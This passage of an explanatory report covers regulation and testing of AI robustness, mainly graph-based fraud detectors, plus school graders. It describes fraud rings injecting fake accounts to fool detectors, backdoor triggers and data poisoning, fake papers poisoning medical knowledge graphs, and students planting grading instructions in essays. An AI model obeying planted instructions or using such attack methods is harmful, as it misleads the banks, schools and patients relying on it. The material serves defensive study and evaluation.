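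Neither approach includes a direct question about whether an outsider could profit from an error, so an examiner would have to add one. The factors in Morrison Foerster's summary include reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and provenance (where the data or model came from). Provenance comes closest, but it would not distinguish a bank's ordinary payment records from those that fraudsters created by making real payments.

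The framework suggests that plans for detecting and containing failures may cover outside agents that use the bank's own channels. These would include the unvetted agents that major banks have recently found in customers' accounts.

### State examiners

Federal and state agencies share supervision of American banks. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published an AI resource for state examiners, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. The resource applies to state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies.

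State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The playbook contains questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risks. It also covers generative AI, which federal model-risk guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). Many state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, so the playbook could matter more to them than the federal guidance. Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is a resource for examiners and doesn't set a test for banks to pass.

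*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese AI or agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These concerns are reasonable after recent AI-assisted hacks, but none of the reported questions is about fraud rings that open accounts to manipulate a fraud detector.

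### Compulsory testing in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, payment companies, insurers and other financial companies to test their technology. It therefore covers many companies whose fraud detectors are not classed as high-risk under the AI Act.

DORA's main testing rules require all the companies they cover, except the smallest, to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The possible tests include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, simulated scenarios and penetration tests. A payment company's fraud detector probably supports such a function, but DORA doesn't name data poisoning, evasion or any other attack on a learned model. A company could therefore test the detector's server every year without ever testing how well the detector identifies fraud.

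Companies that the authorities select for their importance and risk must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years. Testers study the criminals likely to target the company, then imitate their methods against its live systems for at least 12 weeks. This testing is much closer to an adaptive attack than anything in the American guidance, because the testers can change tactics when a defence stops them.

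The result depends on the testers' goal. If they try to steal an administrator's password, they will learn nothing about node injection. If they try to get a fraudulent payment past the detector, they could open accounts, build up an ordinary history and see how many accounts they need. Twelve weeks is about long enough to create the three months of activity assumed in the earlier estimate of what fake accounts cost. DORA permits this kind of fraud test when the threat research supports it, but doesn't specifically require one. Even after such a test, fraudsters can change their methods many times before the next one.

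### Schools and exams

The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI in England's schools cover filtering, monitoring, privacy and security. The department updated them in January 2026, adding material on children's mental health and on products that manipulate their users. For security, it asks suppliers to provide strong protection against jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. It also asks them to prevent unauthorised changes to how a product works and to test new versions before release.

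The standard on jailbreaking mainly concerns pupils who try to reach prohibited material. A pupil who ends an essay with an instruction to award full marks interferes with how the product works but isn't looking for such material. A supplier could therefore sell a grader that passes every test of its content filter but adds six points to an essay because of one sentence.

The department's standards don't cover knowledge tracing unless the product includes generative AI. SR 26-2 has the opposite gap, as it covers older kinds of model but not generative ones. The gap in the department's standards matters less, because the stakes of practice software in schools are usually low. The standards are advisory for suppliers, but a school can make them a condition of purchase.

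Exams in England have stricter rules, which are binding on exam boards. Ofqual, the exams regulator, stated in April 2024 that a board would breach its rules if it used AI as the only marker of a student's work, because marking requires human judgement. The rules offer some protection against prompt injection, although Ofqual didn't adopt them for that purpose.

How much protection they offer depends on what the AI does. If a human decides the mark and the AI only checks it for mistakes, a hidden instruction can at most cause or prevent a second look. If a board combined the human's mark with the AI's, a student could keep part of the gain from a hidden instruction, as the Estonian figures suggest. Ofqual's position rules out the arrangement most open to manipulation but doesn't establish how well an AI assistant should resist it.

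In the United States, states and local districts make most decisions about school software. The federal Department of Education issued guidance in July 2025 that allows schools to spend federal grants on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and career advice, as long as they follow existing law. Its principles include keeping educators in charge and protecting students' privacy. The guidance doesn't call for schools or suppliers to test whether students can manipulate a model, so a district that wants an AI grader tested this way would have to require it in the contract.

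### Binding rules and advice

| Authority and document | Status | Provision on attacks or testing |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress: section 524B | Binding on makers of connected devices | Requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity; names no attack on models |
| FDA: draft guidance on AI devices, 2025 | Advisory | Names data poisoning and evasion; suggests fuzz and penetration testing |
| US bank regulators: SR 26-2 | Advisory | Recommends validation and monitoring; doesn't name adversarial testing |
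| OCC: "Super Intelligence" framework | Advisory, for examiners | Scales testing to the use; treats agents' permissions as part of the attack surface |
| State bank supervisors: AI playbook | Advisory, for examiners | Provides questions, document requests and risk tiers |
| EU: DORA | Binding on financial companies | Requires security testing, including simulated attacks at selected companies; names no attack on models |
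| UK Department for Education: product standards | Advisory for suppliers | Names jailbreaking; asks for tests of new versions |
| Ofqual: position on AI marking | Applies binding rules for exam boards | Rules out AI as the only marker; sets no attack test |
| US Department of Education: 2025 guidance | Advisory | None |

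## How can robustness be tested, and when does a test mislead?

None of these authorities explains how to test a model against manipulation, so a bank, hospital or exam board has to design the test itself. The main difficulty is telling a strong defence from a weak attack, because the model keeps its accuracy in both cases.

### Designing the test

A robustness test starts with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. For a payment-fraud detector, the attacker might be a fraud ring that wants to empty one account. The ring can open accounts and send small payments, but it can't see the model and learns only whether a payment went through. If a supplier calls its detector "robust" without giving these details, the bank can't check the claim.

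Testers should set the attack budget in units that the attacker pays for. Researchers usually count changed links, often as a percentage of the graph. A 5% budget allows 253 changes in a citation graph with 5,069 links, but 50 million in a payment graph with a billion links, far more than any fraud ring could make. A ring's main expense is accounts, since a small transfer between two existing accounts costs almost nothing. At the earlier estimate of $210 for a convincing fake account, a bank could test its detector against 10, 50 and 100 accounts and report these budgets as $2,100, $10,500 and $21,000. For a medical knowledge graph, the unit might be a published paper, and for an exam, it might be a submitted essay.

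The attack should also go through the whole pipeline, including identity checks, fixed rules and investigators. Testers who write fake accounts straight into the model's graph will overstate the danger from attackers whom the identity checks would stop. Testing only the finished model can understate the danger from poisoned data, which takes effect when the developers retrain. To measure the effect of poisoning, testers have to alter the data, retrain the model and then check its errors.

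The attack must adapt to the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for this in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* Testers work out how the defence operates, then try simple attacks, such as changing one link at a time and keeping whichever change does the most damage, before moving to attacks that use gradients. Some defences make gradients useless without making the model safer, for example by cutting links with an all-or-nothing rule. Testers can replace that rule with a smooth approximation to plan the attack, but must restore the full defence before measuring the result. They should also choose the attack's objective carefully, because an attack that maximises average error can use up its allowed changes on cases the model already gets wrong.

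The report should give the worst result at each attack budget. If a bank tries three attacks and measures the share of a criminal ring's frauds that its detector misses under each, it should report the highest share at each budget.

| Fake accounts | Random links | Attack planned on a substitute model | Attack adapted to the defence | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
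| 10 | 6% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 7% | 19% | 29% | 31% |

The last result is 31% because a ring that can afford 100 accounts can stop at 50.

Each result also needs a margin of error. If an attack fails on all 50 randomly chosen accounts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Failing on 300 accounts would lower that limit to 1%. These limits allow for luck in the choice of accounts, but not for whether a different attack would have worked.

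### Defences for graph models

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They look for the most damaging change within a budget, adjust the model to cope with it, and repeat:

choose θ to minimise the maximum, over G′ in B(G), of loss(θ, G′)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, B(G) is again the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, and the loss measures the model's error. In experiments by Heijmans and colleagues, this kind of retraining limited the damage from rerouted payments.

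Adversarial training assumes that the developers start with an untampered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that if an attacker has already poisoned the graph, teaching the model to be stable around it could reinforce the attack. They regard adversarial training against changed links as an unsolved problem and attribute the gains reported so far to other techniques used alongside it. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025) add in *KCES* that adversarial training often protects only against attacks the developers already know.

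Another approach is to remove suspicious links before the model uses the graph. Jaccard-GCN divides the number of features two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has, and cuts the link between them if the result is too low. For example, if two papers contain 40 different words between them and share 2, they score 0.05. Jia and colleagues' method estimates how much each link affects the difficulty of learning from the graph, then cuts the links with the largest effect.

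A model can also keep every neighbour but give some less weight. GNNGuard does this in each round of message passing by comparing the nodes' current lists of numbers, and gives no weight to neighbours that differ too much. Soft-Median moves the summary of a neighbourhood towards the median, so a few extreme neighbours have little influence.

The four-account example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, shows why such a defence needs an adaptive test. The table gives the number of fake accounts needed to remove the flag.

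| Score of each fake account | Fakes needed if the model uses the mean | Fakes needed if it uses the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

A tester who repeats the old attack with three accounts at 0.1 will find that the median stops it. But an attacker who knows about the median can use four accounts at 0.4, whose histories can be much less convincing. The median makes the model easier to fool with those accounts.

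### When dissimilar neighbours are normal

Cutting or down-weighting links between dissimilar nodes makes sense if genuine links mostly join similar ones. In Cora ML, one of the citation graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 80% of links join papers in the same class, so a link between very different papers is suspicious. In a payment graph, links between dissimilar nodes are often normal, because people routinely pay shops, landlords and strangers.

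A mule account, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, might belong to a 19-year-old student who has received $3,000 from each of twelve retired people with no connection to one another. Those twelve links are the evidence of fraud, but a similarity filter might cut them all because the senders look nothing like the student. The criminals can also open fake accounts that resemble an ordinary student's and link them to the mule, and the filter will keep those links.

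A filter like CARE-GNN's, which uses confirmed frauds to learn which neighbours are informative, should avoid some of these mistakes. But it needs enough correctly labelled frauds to learn from, and a successful attack can keep the bank from getting them.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In the early 2020s, researchers rarely tested defences for graph neural networks (GNNs) against adaptive attacks. They usually planned an attack on an undefended GNN, applied the defence to the altered graph, and measured how much accuracy it recovered. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven from across the range before running any experiments, and designed adaptive attacks against each one. They used two citation graphs with fewer than 2,500 papers each.

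The adapted attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average, measured by a score that combines accuracy across many attack budgets. For attacks on the whole test set, the score counts only accuracy above that of a neural network that ignores the links, because below that level the defender would do better without the graph. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference.

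SVD-GCN, which keeps the broad pattern of links and discards the fine detail, failed worst. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the links. The attack used links to very well-connected papers because those survived the filtering. Developing a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

Some of these attacks would be harder to carry out against a bank. Deleting links was especially effective against GNNGuard, Soft-Median and a third defence, GRAND, but a fraudster can't erase a payment that the bank has recorded. A fraud ring could still remove other kinds of link, for example by no longer sharing a phone number.

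Practice has changed only partly since then. Jia and colleagues still altered their graphs before applying the defence. *RGDM* (2026) calls this the commonly used protocol, but adds a test in which the attacker knows about the defence and alters the graph that the defence produces. *GPromptShield* (2026) tests its defence on about 2,700 graphs from the collection that Mujkanovic and colleagues released. Testing on these ready-made graphs can quickly expose a weak defence, but passing proves little. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had not included the attacks designed for it.

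### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, compared attacks and defences under the same rules. They tested six published attacks and a simple one of their own on four undefended graph neural networks and nine defended ones. Four of the six test graphs were citation networks. The other two, Chameleon and Squirrel, link Wikipedia pages, and neighbouring pages often belong to different classes. The attacker could see the training data but not the model, and could change one to five links for each target.

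The study took 453,461 training runs, 78% of them to tune the models. Many earlier studies had attacked models with fixed settings, although a company would normally tune a model before using it. Tuning sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the attacks' success rates, by about five percentage points on average.

The choice of targets mattered more. Earlier studies typically attacked the ten nodes the model classified with the most confidence, the ten it classified with the least and twenty random ones, which could leave out well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest. Choosing targets by their number of links lowered attack success rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points. On Cora, a citation graph, three of the strongest attacks caused undefended models to misclassify 88% of nodes with one link but only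 6% of nodes with fourteen. Customers who seldom use a payment service, and so have few links, may be similarly vulnerable.

How the attacks ranked also depended on the kind of graph. The table shows each attack's average rank against undefended models, where 1 is the strongest of the seven.

| Attack | Three smaller citation graphs | Two Wikipedia graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, an early and widely used attack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
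| FGA, a fast gradient attack | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| The team's simple attack | 6.27 | 2.33 |

The simple attack adds or removes links partly at random. To add one, it samples some nodes and links the target to whichever has the most connections. It computes no gradients and took 0.17 seconds for 50 targets on Cora, while one of the more sophisticated attacks took 159 seconds. Yet it was the most successful of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models. The sophisticated attacks were mostly prepared on an undefended GCN, so a defence may score well against them partly because they were prepared on a different model.

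GNNGuard did best on the smaller citation graphs. Attackers who could change one link fooled it about 5% of the time in evasion tests and 6% in poisoning tests. However, Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed around each defence's main mechanism, because they were studying attackers who don't know which defence they face. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defences, including GNNGuard, and named only GRAND and the Soft-Median defence as keeping some of their robustness.

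The benchmark did include one attack that could prepare directly on the defended model. This access made little difference overall, and against one defence on Cora it lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 27.7%. An attacker who knows about a defence can always fall back on the attack they would have used otherwise, so the extra knowledge should never reduce their success. The lower figure suggests that the attack failed to find the best changes, so it is weak evidence that the defence works.

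GNNGuard's result on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, is the clearest example of a misleading score. GNNGuard deleted every link in the graph and classified each page separately, so every attack had a success rate of zero. Because the benchmark attacks only pages that the model classifies correctly, this score doesn't measure how many pages it got wrong before any attack. On Squirrel, the other Wikipedia graph, changing one link fooled GNNGuard 31% of the time.

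Ngo and colleagues interpret the low attack success rates on the Wikipedia graphs in two incompatible ways. In the main text they take them as a sign that the defences work better there, but in an appendix they take them as a sign that several defences have broken down. Reporting accuracy on the untouched graph beside each success rate would help to settle the question, and a bank should ask its supplier for both figures.

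None of the six graphs contained financial fraud. Size is another obstacle, since only three of the seven attacks could finish on the largest graph (169,343 papers) within the time and memory limits. To test a payment graph with billions of nodes, a bank would need attacks that examine only the part of the graph near the target. One such attack fooled an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN) on the largest graph 37% of the time with one changed link and 59% of the time with five.

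### What a passed test can show

Let S(G) be the set of altered graphs that the testers tried, including the original. It is only part of B(G), so

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst graph in S(G) ≤ ordinary accuracy

Better attacks can only lower the middle figure. Testers also can't try every possible attack. In a graph of a million accounts, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ways to link one account to three others, and checking a million of them every second would take more than 5,000 years. Gradients help testers find the promising ones, but only a proof can show that none of the rest would work.

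A failed robustness test proves that the model is vulnerable, because the testers have found an attack that works. Passing shows only that the attacks they tried did not succeed with the resources they used. This is still useful to a bank that is mainly worried about fraud rings that buy ready-made methods. The bank can also repeat the same attacks each time it retrains its fraud detector, and investigate if the detector starts to miss more frauds.

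Passing a test is stronger evidence of robustness when the testers worked longer and knew more about the system. If experts who know the defence spend a month on it and find no attack that costs less than $20,000, many fraud rings will probably not find one either. The bank learns much less if the testers spend an afternoon running standard software. A test report should therefore state how long the testers worked and what they knew about the system.

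### Reading one defence's evaluation

In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PRAETORIAN, their defence against backdoors, unusually thoroughly. A backdoor is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker attaches a small group of extra nodes, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives those examples a chosen label. The model learns to associate the trigger with the label, so the attacker can later attach a similar trigger to another node to get the same label. A fraud ring might use this to teach a detector that any account linked to a certain kind of cluster is honest.

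PRAETORIAN gives each node two scores. One measures how easily a neural network can reconstruct the node's features from its surroundings, and the other measures how much hiding those features changes the predictions for its neighbours. An effective trigger should score highly on at least one. PRAETORIAN removes the suspicious nodes and trains the model to unlearn their connection with the attacker's label.

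Across four attacks and four public graphs, PRAETORIAN cut the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%, while GNNGuard cut it only to 35.1%. PRAETORIAN also raised very few false alarms, wrongly flagging an average of at most about three nodes per run on graphs with no attack.

Attacks designed to avoid PRAETORIAN's two scores did better. Single-node triggers attached only to examples that already had the desired label reached success rates of 18.1%. Another attack added random noise to larger triggers or poisoned more examples, and could succeed at least 80% of the time on Cora. An attacker with partial knowledge of the defence succeeded 3.0% of the time, and one with full knowledge never succeeded. Since more knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, the 0% result probably understates what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

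Yang, Tang and colleagues report the 80% figure, but argue that the attacker faces a dilemma because so many noisy nodes would be conspicuous. Whether the nodes would be noticed depends on the size of the graph and on whether anyone is looking for them. A few hundred extra nodes would stand out in Cora, which has about 2,700, but not in a payment graph with billions.

The price of an attack is a better guide for a bank. The standard attacks on Cora poisoned ten examples with three trigger nodes each, which would cost $6,300 at $210 per fake account. A bank considering PRAETORIAN would need to test on its own payment data how many fake accounts the noisy attack requires and whether its staff would notice them.

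## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

One line of arithmetic was enough for a proof in the four-account example, but a real network has thousands of learned numbers and several rounds of message passing. The three main ways to certify such a network's robustness are to have a solver search all the allowed changes, to combine the model's predictions on many randomized copies of the graph, and to split the graph into parts and take a vote among the predictions from each part.

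### Searching every allowed change

Exact verification turns the question into constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a verifier that works this way.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an attacker could clear a flagged account by deleting up to two nearby links. Each of these links gets a variable, which is 1 if the attacker deletes the link and 0 otherwise, and the variables can add up to at most two. More constraints reproduce the model's calculations, and a final constraint requires the score for "honest" to be at least as high as the score for "fraud". Any solution is a working attack. If the solver proves no solution exists, deleting up to two nearby links cannot clear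 the account.

This is the strongest guarantee available, because the verifier gives the right answer whenever it finishes, but it can take a long time. GNNev saves some time by first calculating the range of values each number in the network could take. It also adds the network's layers one at a time, starting from the last, and can sometimes complete the proof without considering more distant neighbours.

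Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on networks with three rounds of message passing, using one processor core and a limit of 300 seconds per case. Their graphs ranged from Cora, with 2,708 research papers, to a Yelp fraud dataset with 45,954 nodes, and they allowed between 1 and 50 links to be changed. On Cora, GNNev took an average of five to eight seconds per paper and settled every case, even with 50 deletions allowed. In that test, each node added up its neighbours' numbers, and the proof had to rule out only one of the six possible wrong classes.

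GNNev did much worse at verifying the classification of whole graphs. On a set of 600 enzyme graphs with about 33 nodes each, it settled only 152 cases with a budget of five deletions.

The size of the Yelp graph also makes the method look more scalable than it is. The team sampled nodes from Yelp and a similar Amazon dataset, choosing only those with at most 200 other nodes within three steps. Many bank customers would not meet that condition, because anyone who has paid a large shop is two steps away from all its other customers.

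The tests of added links were even more limited. GNNev checks only new links on a list that the user supplies, and for these graphs the list contained one randomly chosen link into each node. A fraudster can also add links that are not on the list. The user can supply a longer list, but the running time grows quickly with its length.

Exact verification is also useful when it finds that a model isn't robust. One feature in the Amazon data is the length of a reviewer's username. For a network that averages over neighbours, GNNev found that changing this length to a value between 1 and 10 characters was enough to change the verdict for 29.1% of the tested users. A bank could use a verifier in the same way, to search thoroughly for attacks on small neighbourhoods.

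### Classifying random copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes thousands of copies of the graph, randomly adds or removes parts of each, and has the model classify the same account in every copy. The most common classification becomes the final result. This works with any model because the defender needs only its outputs. The guarantee applies to the final result, not to the model's classification of the original graph.

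A simple version shows where the proof comes from. Suppose each copy drops every account except the one under judgement with probability 0.9, along with all its links, and that 95% of copies give the verdict "fraud". A ring then injects r fake accounts. All the fakes disappear from a share 0.9ʳ of the copies, which then look just as they would have without the attack. The share of copies with the verdict "fraud" is therefore at least

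0.95 × 0.9ʳ

With six fake accounts this is 0.505, so the flag stays. With seven it is 0.454, and the proof no longer holds, although the flag might still stay. The fake accounts can have any number of links, because removing an account also removes its links.

The drawback is that each copy gives the model only about a tenth of the accounts. If the copies dropped only half of the accounts, the bound for a single fake would be 0.475, and the bank could not prove robustness against even one fake.

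The bank also has to estimate the 95% from a sample, because calculating it exactly is often infeasible (*EvA*, 2025). If 9,500 out of 10,000 copies give the verdict "fraud", the true share is probably at least 94.6%, which is still enough to prove the result for six fakes. But at 95% confidence, a bank that certifies 1,000 accounts should expect up to 50 of the certificates to be based on an overestimate.

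Some smoothing methods add random links as well as removing them, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AuditVotes* that adding each missing link with a probability of 0.1 brings accuracy below 50%. In a citation graph of about 3,000 papers, that gives each paper about 300 random neighbours, compared with five or six real ones.

Before the model classifies each copy, AuditVotes removes links between dissimilar nodes and adds links between similar ones in an attempt to repair it. It then discards low-confidence classifications. Lai and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after both steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right and for which the proof holds. On the Citeseer citation graph, with up to 20 added links, AuditVotes raised it from 14.7% to 72.6%.

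The AuditVotes certificate covers new links between existing nodes but not injected nodes. Its repair step would also be risky in a payment graph, for the same reason that other similarity filters are.

Smoothing usually scales better than exact verification, but it still takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes using a substitute that needs less computation for most cases and limiting how often it wrongly approves a case. That limit holds on average across cases, so it offers less assurance against fraudsters, who will look for the cases that the substitute gets wrong.

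### Thirty votes

Voting avoids random sampling. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version in which a bank assigns every link to one of, say, 30 groups. It does this with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the link's two account numbers into a number that looks random. Each group contains all the accounts but only its own links. The model classifies the account being checked once in each group, and the bank uses the majority result.

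Suppose the vote is 22 for "fraud" and 8 for "honest". Adding or deleting a link affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

| Changed links | Worst possible vote (fraud–honest) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22–8 | Flag |
| 6 | 16–14 | Flag |
| 7 | 15–15 | Tie |
| 8 | 14–16 | Clear |

The flag is therefore certain to survive six changed links. In general, the number of changes covered is

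(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. A bank that treats ties as fraud can extend the proof from six links to seven. Rerouting a payment uses up two changes, because it deletes one link and adds another.

The proof has no sampling error and holds even if the attacker knows the model and the hash function. The bank has to run the model 30 times instead of once, and each run uses only about a thirtieth of the links. The number of changes the proof covers can never exceed half the number of groups, so protecting against 100 changed links would require at least 200 groups.

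### One account with seven links

A proof for six links doesn't cover a fraud ring that adds a single new account making seven small payments. Each payment adds a link, and the seven links can fall into seven different groups and change seven votes. The fake insurance claims in the experiments by Choi and colleagues could also have up to seven links each.

Li and Wang solve this problem by grouping accounts instead of links. They treat each link as two one-way channels for information, one in each direction, and put all of an account's outgoing channels in the same group. A fake account can still receive information in the other 29 groups but can't send any there, so it can influence only one vote.

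If the vote under this scheme is again 22 to 8, the proof covers up to six injected accounts with any number of links. A ring would need at least seven accounts to exceed that limit, which would cost at least $1,470 at the earlier estimate of $210 for a convincing fake account. The proof doesn't cover changes to the flagged account's own record, because the model uses that record in all 30 groups.

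Li and Wang compared their method with an earlier smoothing method designed for injected nodes. Voting by node gave much higher certified accuracy when each injected node had five links, and it was far faster. The table gives the time each method took to classify the test nodes and, for the two defences, to certify the results.

| Graph | Undefended GNN | Smoothing | Voting by node |
|---|---|---|---|
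| Cora-ML (2,995 papers) | 0.01 seconds | 28 minutes | 7 seconds |
| PubMed (19,717 papers) | 0.02 seconds | 17 hours | 43 seconds |
| Amazon-C (13,752 products) | 0.08 seconds | 4.4 hours | 36 seconds |

They also tried voting on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. Accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and the time to classify the test products rose from about one second to 107 seconds.

### Proofs against poisoned training data

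Li and Wang's method assumes that nobody tampered with the model during training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to poisoned training graphs with PGNNCert, which trains a separate model on each group. An injected account can therefore corrupt only one model, however many links it has. A changed link between two existing accounts can corrupt two models, because the link's two channels may be in different groups.

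With 50 groups, the proofs covered up to 25 changes, but training took up to 50 times as much computation. On Cora-ML with 60 groups, the certified accuracy for 25 changes was 58.8%.

These methods lose little accuracy on untouched data. The table gives figures for an ordinary GCN and for the two voting methods when they group by node. The last column, from *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for a plain neural network that ignores links. These figures are only roughly comparable with the others because that study divided the data differently.

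| Graph | Ordinary GCN | AGNNCert | PGNNCert | Network that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 68% | 68% | 74.0% |
| Citeseer | 66% | 67% | 67% | 70.4% |
| PubMed | 86% | 82% | 85% | 73.1% |
| Amazon-C | 81% | 76% | 81% | Not reported |

The network in the last column doesn't use links, so its certified accuracy against changed links equals its ordinary accuracy, however many links an attacker changes. It also needs only one model. A certificate for a graph model is therefore worth having only if the certified accuracy is higher than this network's accuracy.

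Gosch and colleagues reran PGNNCert with its published code and data splits. On every graph they tried, it did worse than the network that ignores links, so they call its guarantees against changed links vacuous. The published figures for PubMed are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, since PGNNCert's 85% before any attack is well above 73.1%. The result may depend on the design of the network used for comparison.

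Dividing a graph into many groups leaves few links in each. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found that plain voting with more than about 30 groups was less accurate than ignoring the links. Their method, ST-GPA, trains a first network in each group, adds artificial links between nodes that probably belong to the same class, and trains a second network on the result. This brought accuracy back to roughly 70–80% even with 800 groups, which are enough for a proof to cover up to 400 poisoned links.

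Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so 800 groups contain about ten real links each. ST-GPA can add up to 20 times as many invented links as the original graph had, so nearly all the links that the final classifier uses are guesses.

ST-GPA can also certify against poisoned labels, such as a bank record that lists a fraudster as honest. But when the attacker could poison both labels and links, it produced hardly any usable certificates on the smaller graphs, even against a single change.

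### Would voting work on payments?

In tests on artificial graphs, ST-GPA began to help when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class. A payment graph could meet that threshold and still be unsuitable. If 1% of customers are fraudsters and everyone links at random, 98% of links join customers of the same class, but 99% of a fraudster's links go to honest customers.

Voting also breaks up the patterns that make a graph useful for detecting fraud. If the bank spreads the mule account's twelve payments from retired strangers over 30 groups, about 20 groups will contain none of them and most of the rest will contain one. The model never processes all twelve together. Unless the student's own record looks suspicious, most of the votes will probably be "honest", and the bank will have a proof that this wrong answer is stable.

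Longer paths also lose information. In Weixin Pay's graph, users are connected only through risk events, so information passes between two users only if both links on the path fall into the same group, which happens for about one path in 30.

This doesn't rule out certificates for payment models, but it suggests that the figures from citation graphs are a poor guide, because a paper's own words usually reveal its subject. A bank would need to use its own data to compare the certified accuracy of a voting model with the accuracy of a good model that uses only each customer's record.

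### What no certificate covers

A certificate gives a bank no guarantee against a fraud ring that exceeds the attack budget or makes a kind of change the budget doesn't cover, such as altering the personal details on the account being assessed.

The budget counts changes from the graph the bank used to calculate the certificate. A fraud ring willing to wait could add six accounts in January, which might narrow the vote from 22–8 to 16–14 without changing the verdict. If the bank then updates its graph and issues new certificates, the January accounts become part of the starting point, and two more accounts could clear the fraudster. The bank can watch for a shrinking majority, which is a warning sign even when the verdict stays the same.

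A certificate doesn't show that the facts in a knowledge graph are true. If a drug ranking is certified against one changed link, adding a single link can't change the ranking, whether that link is false, like the ones Scorpius plants through fake abstracts, or comes from the first report of a genuine discovery. A drug-repurposing model that is robust to single links will therefore be slow to reflect new evidence. If the graph already contains more false links than the certificate covers, the certificate may protect a ranking that depends on them.

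Errors in extracting links from text can also exceed any reasonable budget. A program that overlooks the word "not" may turn thousands of sentences like "drug X does not treat disease Y" into false links, even without an attacker.

Fake papers are easier to deal with. Gosch and colleagues prove that voting works for any kind of object, as long as each object's group doesn't depend on the other objects. Developers could therefore assign whole papers to groups, build a separate knowledge graph from each group, and let the resulting models vote. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of fake papers, however many false links each one contained. Voting wouldn't help with the missing "not", because the same program would make that mistake in every group.

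Finally, a model's output can be stable but wrong, and certified accuracy can obscure this when fraud is rare. If 1% of a bank's accounts are fraudulent, a model that clears every account has a certified accuracy of 99% against any attack. A supplier should therefore report the share of fraudulent accounts that its model is guaranteed to flag under the attacks its certificate covers.

### How far do certificates reach for language models?

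Certificates for large language models are much less developed. In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues list only approximate verification methods for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An approximate method never certifies an output that an attack within the budget could change, but it may fail to certify one that is safe.

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to graph models that use language models to process the text attached to each node. It classifies 10,000 randomly altered copies of the graph for each certificate. Because the copies vary the graph's links, the guarantee covers changes to those links but not an attacker who rewrites the text.

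Smoothing could in principle be applied to text, since it works with any classifier. An essay grader could make copies of an essay, randomly delete words from each, decide whether each copy should pass, and take the majority verdict. But if someone plants a 20-word instruction in the essay, the simple proof works only if all 20 words are deleted from more than half of the copies. Each word would need a deletion probability of at least 0.966, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. At that rate, each copy of a 500-word essay would keep about 17 words on average.

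Voting is more promising for a medical system that retrieves documents. Suppose a language model reads ten papers separately and recommends one treatment based on eight of them and another based on the other two. If an attacker replaces two of the eight, the original treatment still wins by six votes to four, whatever text or instructions the fake papers contain. Replacing three could produce a tie.

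The hospital would have to run the model ten times and give up answers that depend on combining evidence from several papers. It also couldn't prove that answers about a new drug are robust if only one paper discusses the drug. An essay grader can't use this method at all, because the student writes the entire essay.

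## What protects people when the model is fooled?

Tests cover only the attacks that testers try, and certificates cover only input changes within a stated limit. A bank or hospital therefore has to decide whether to use a model that some attack may still fool, and how to limit the harm if one does.

### The assurance case

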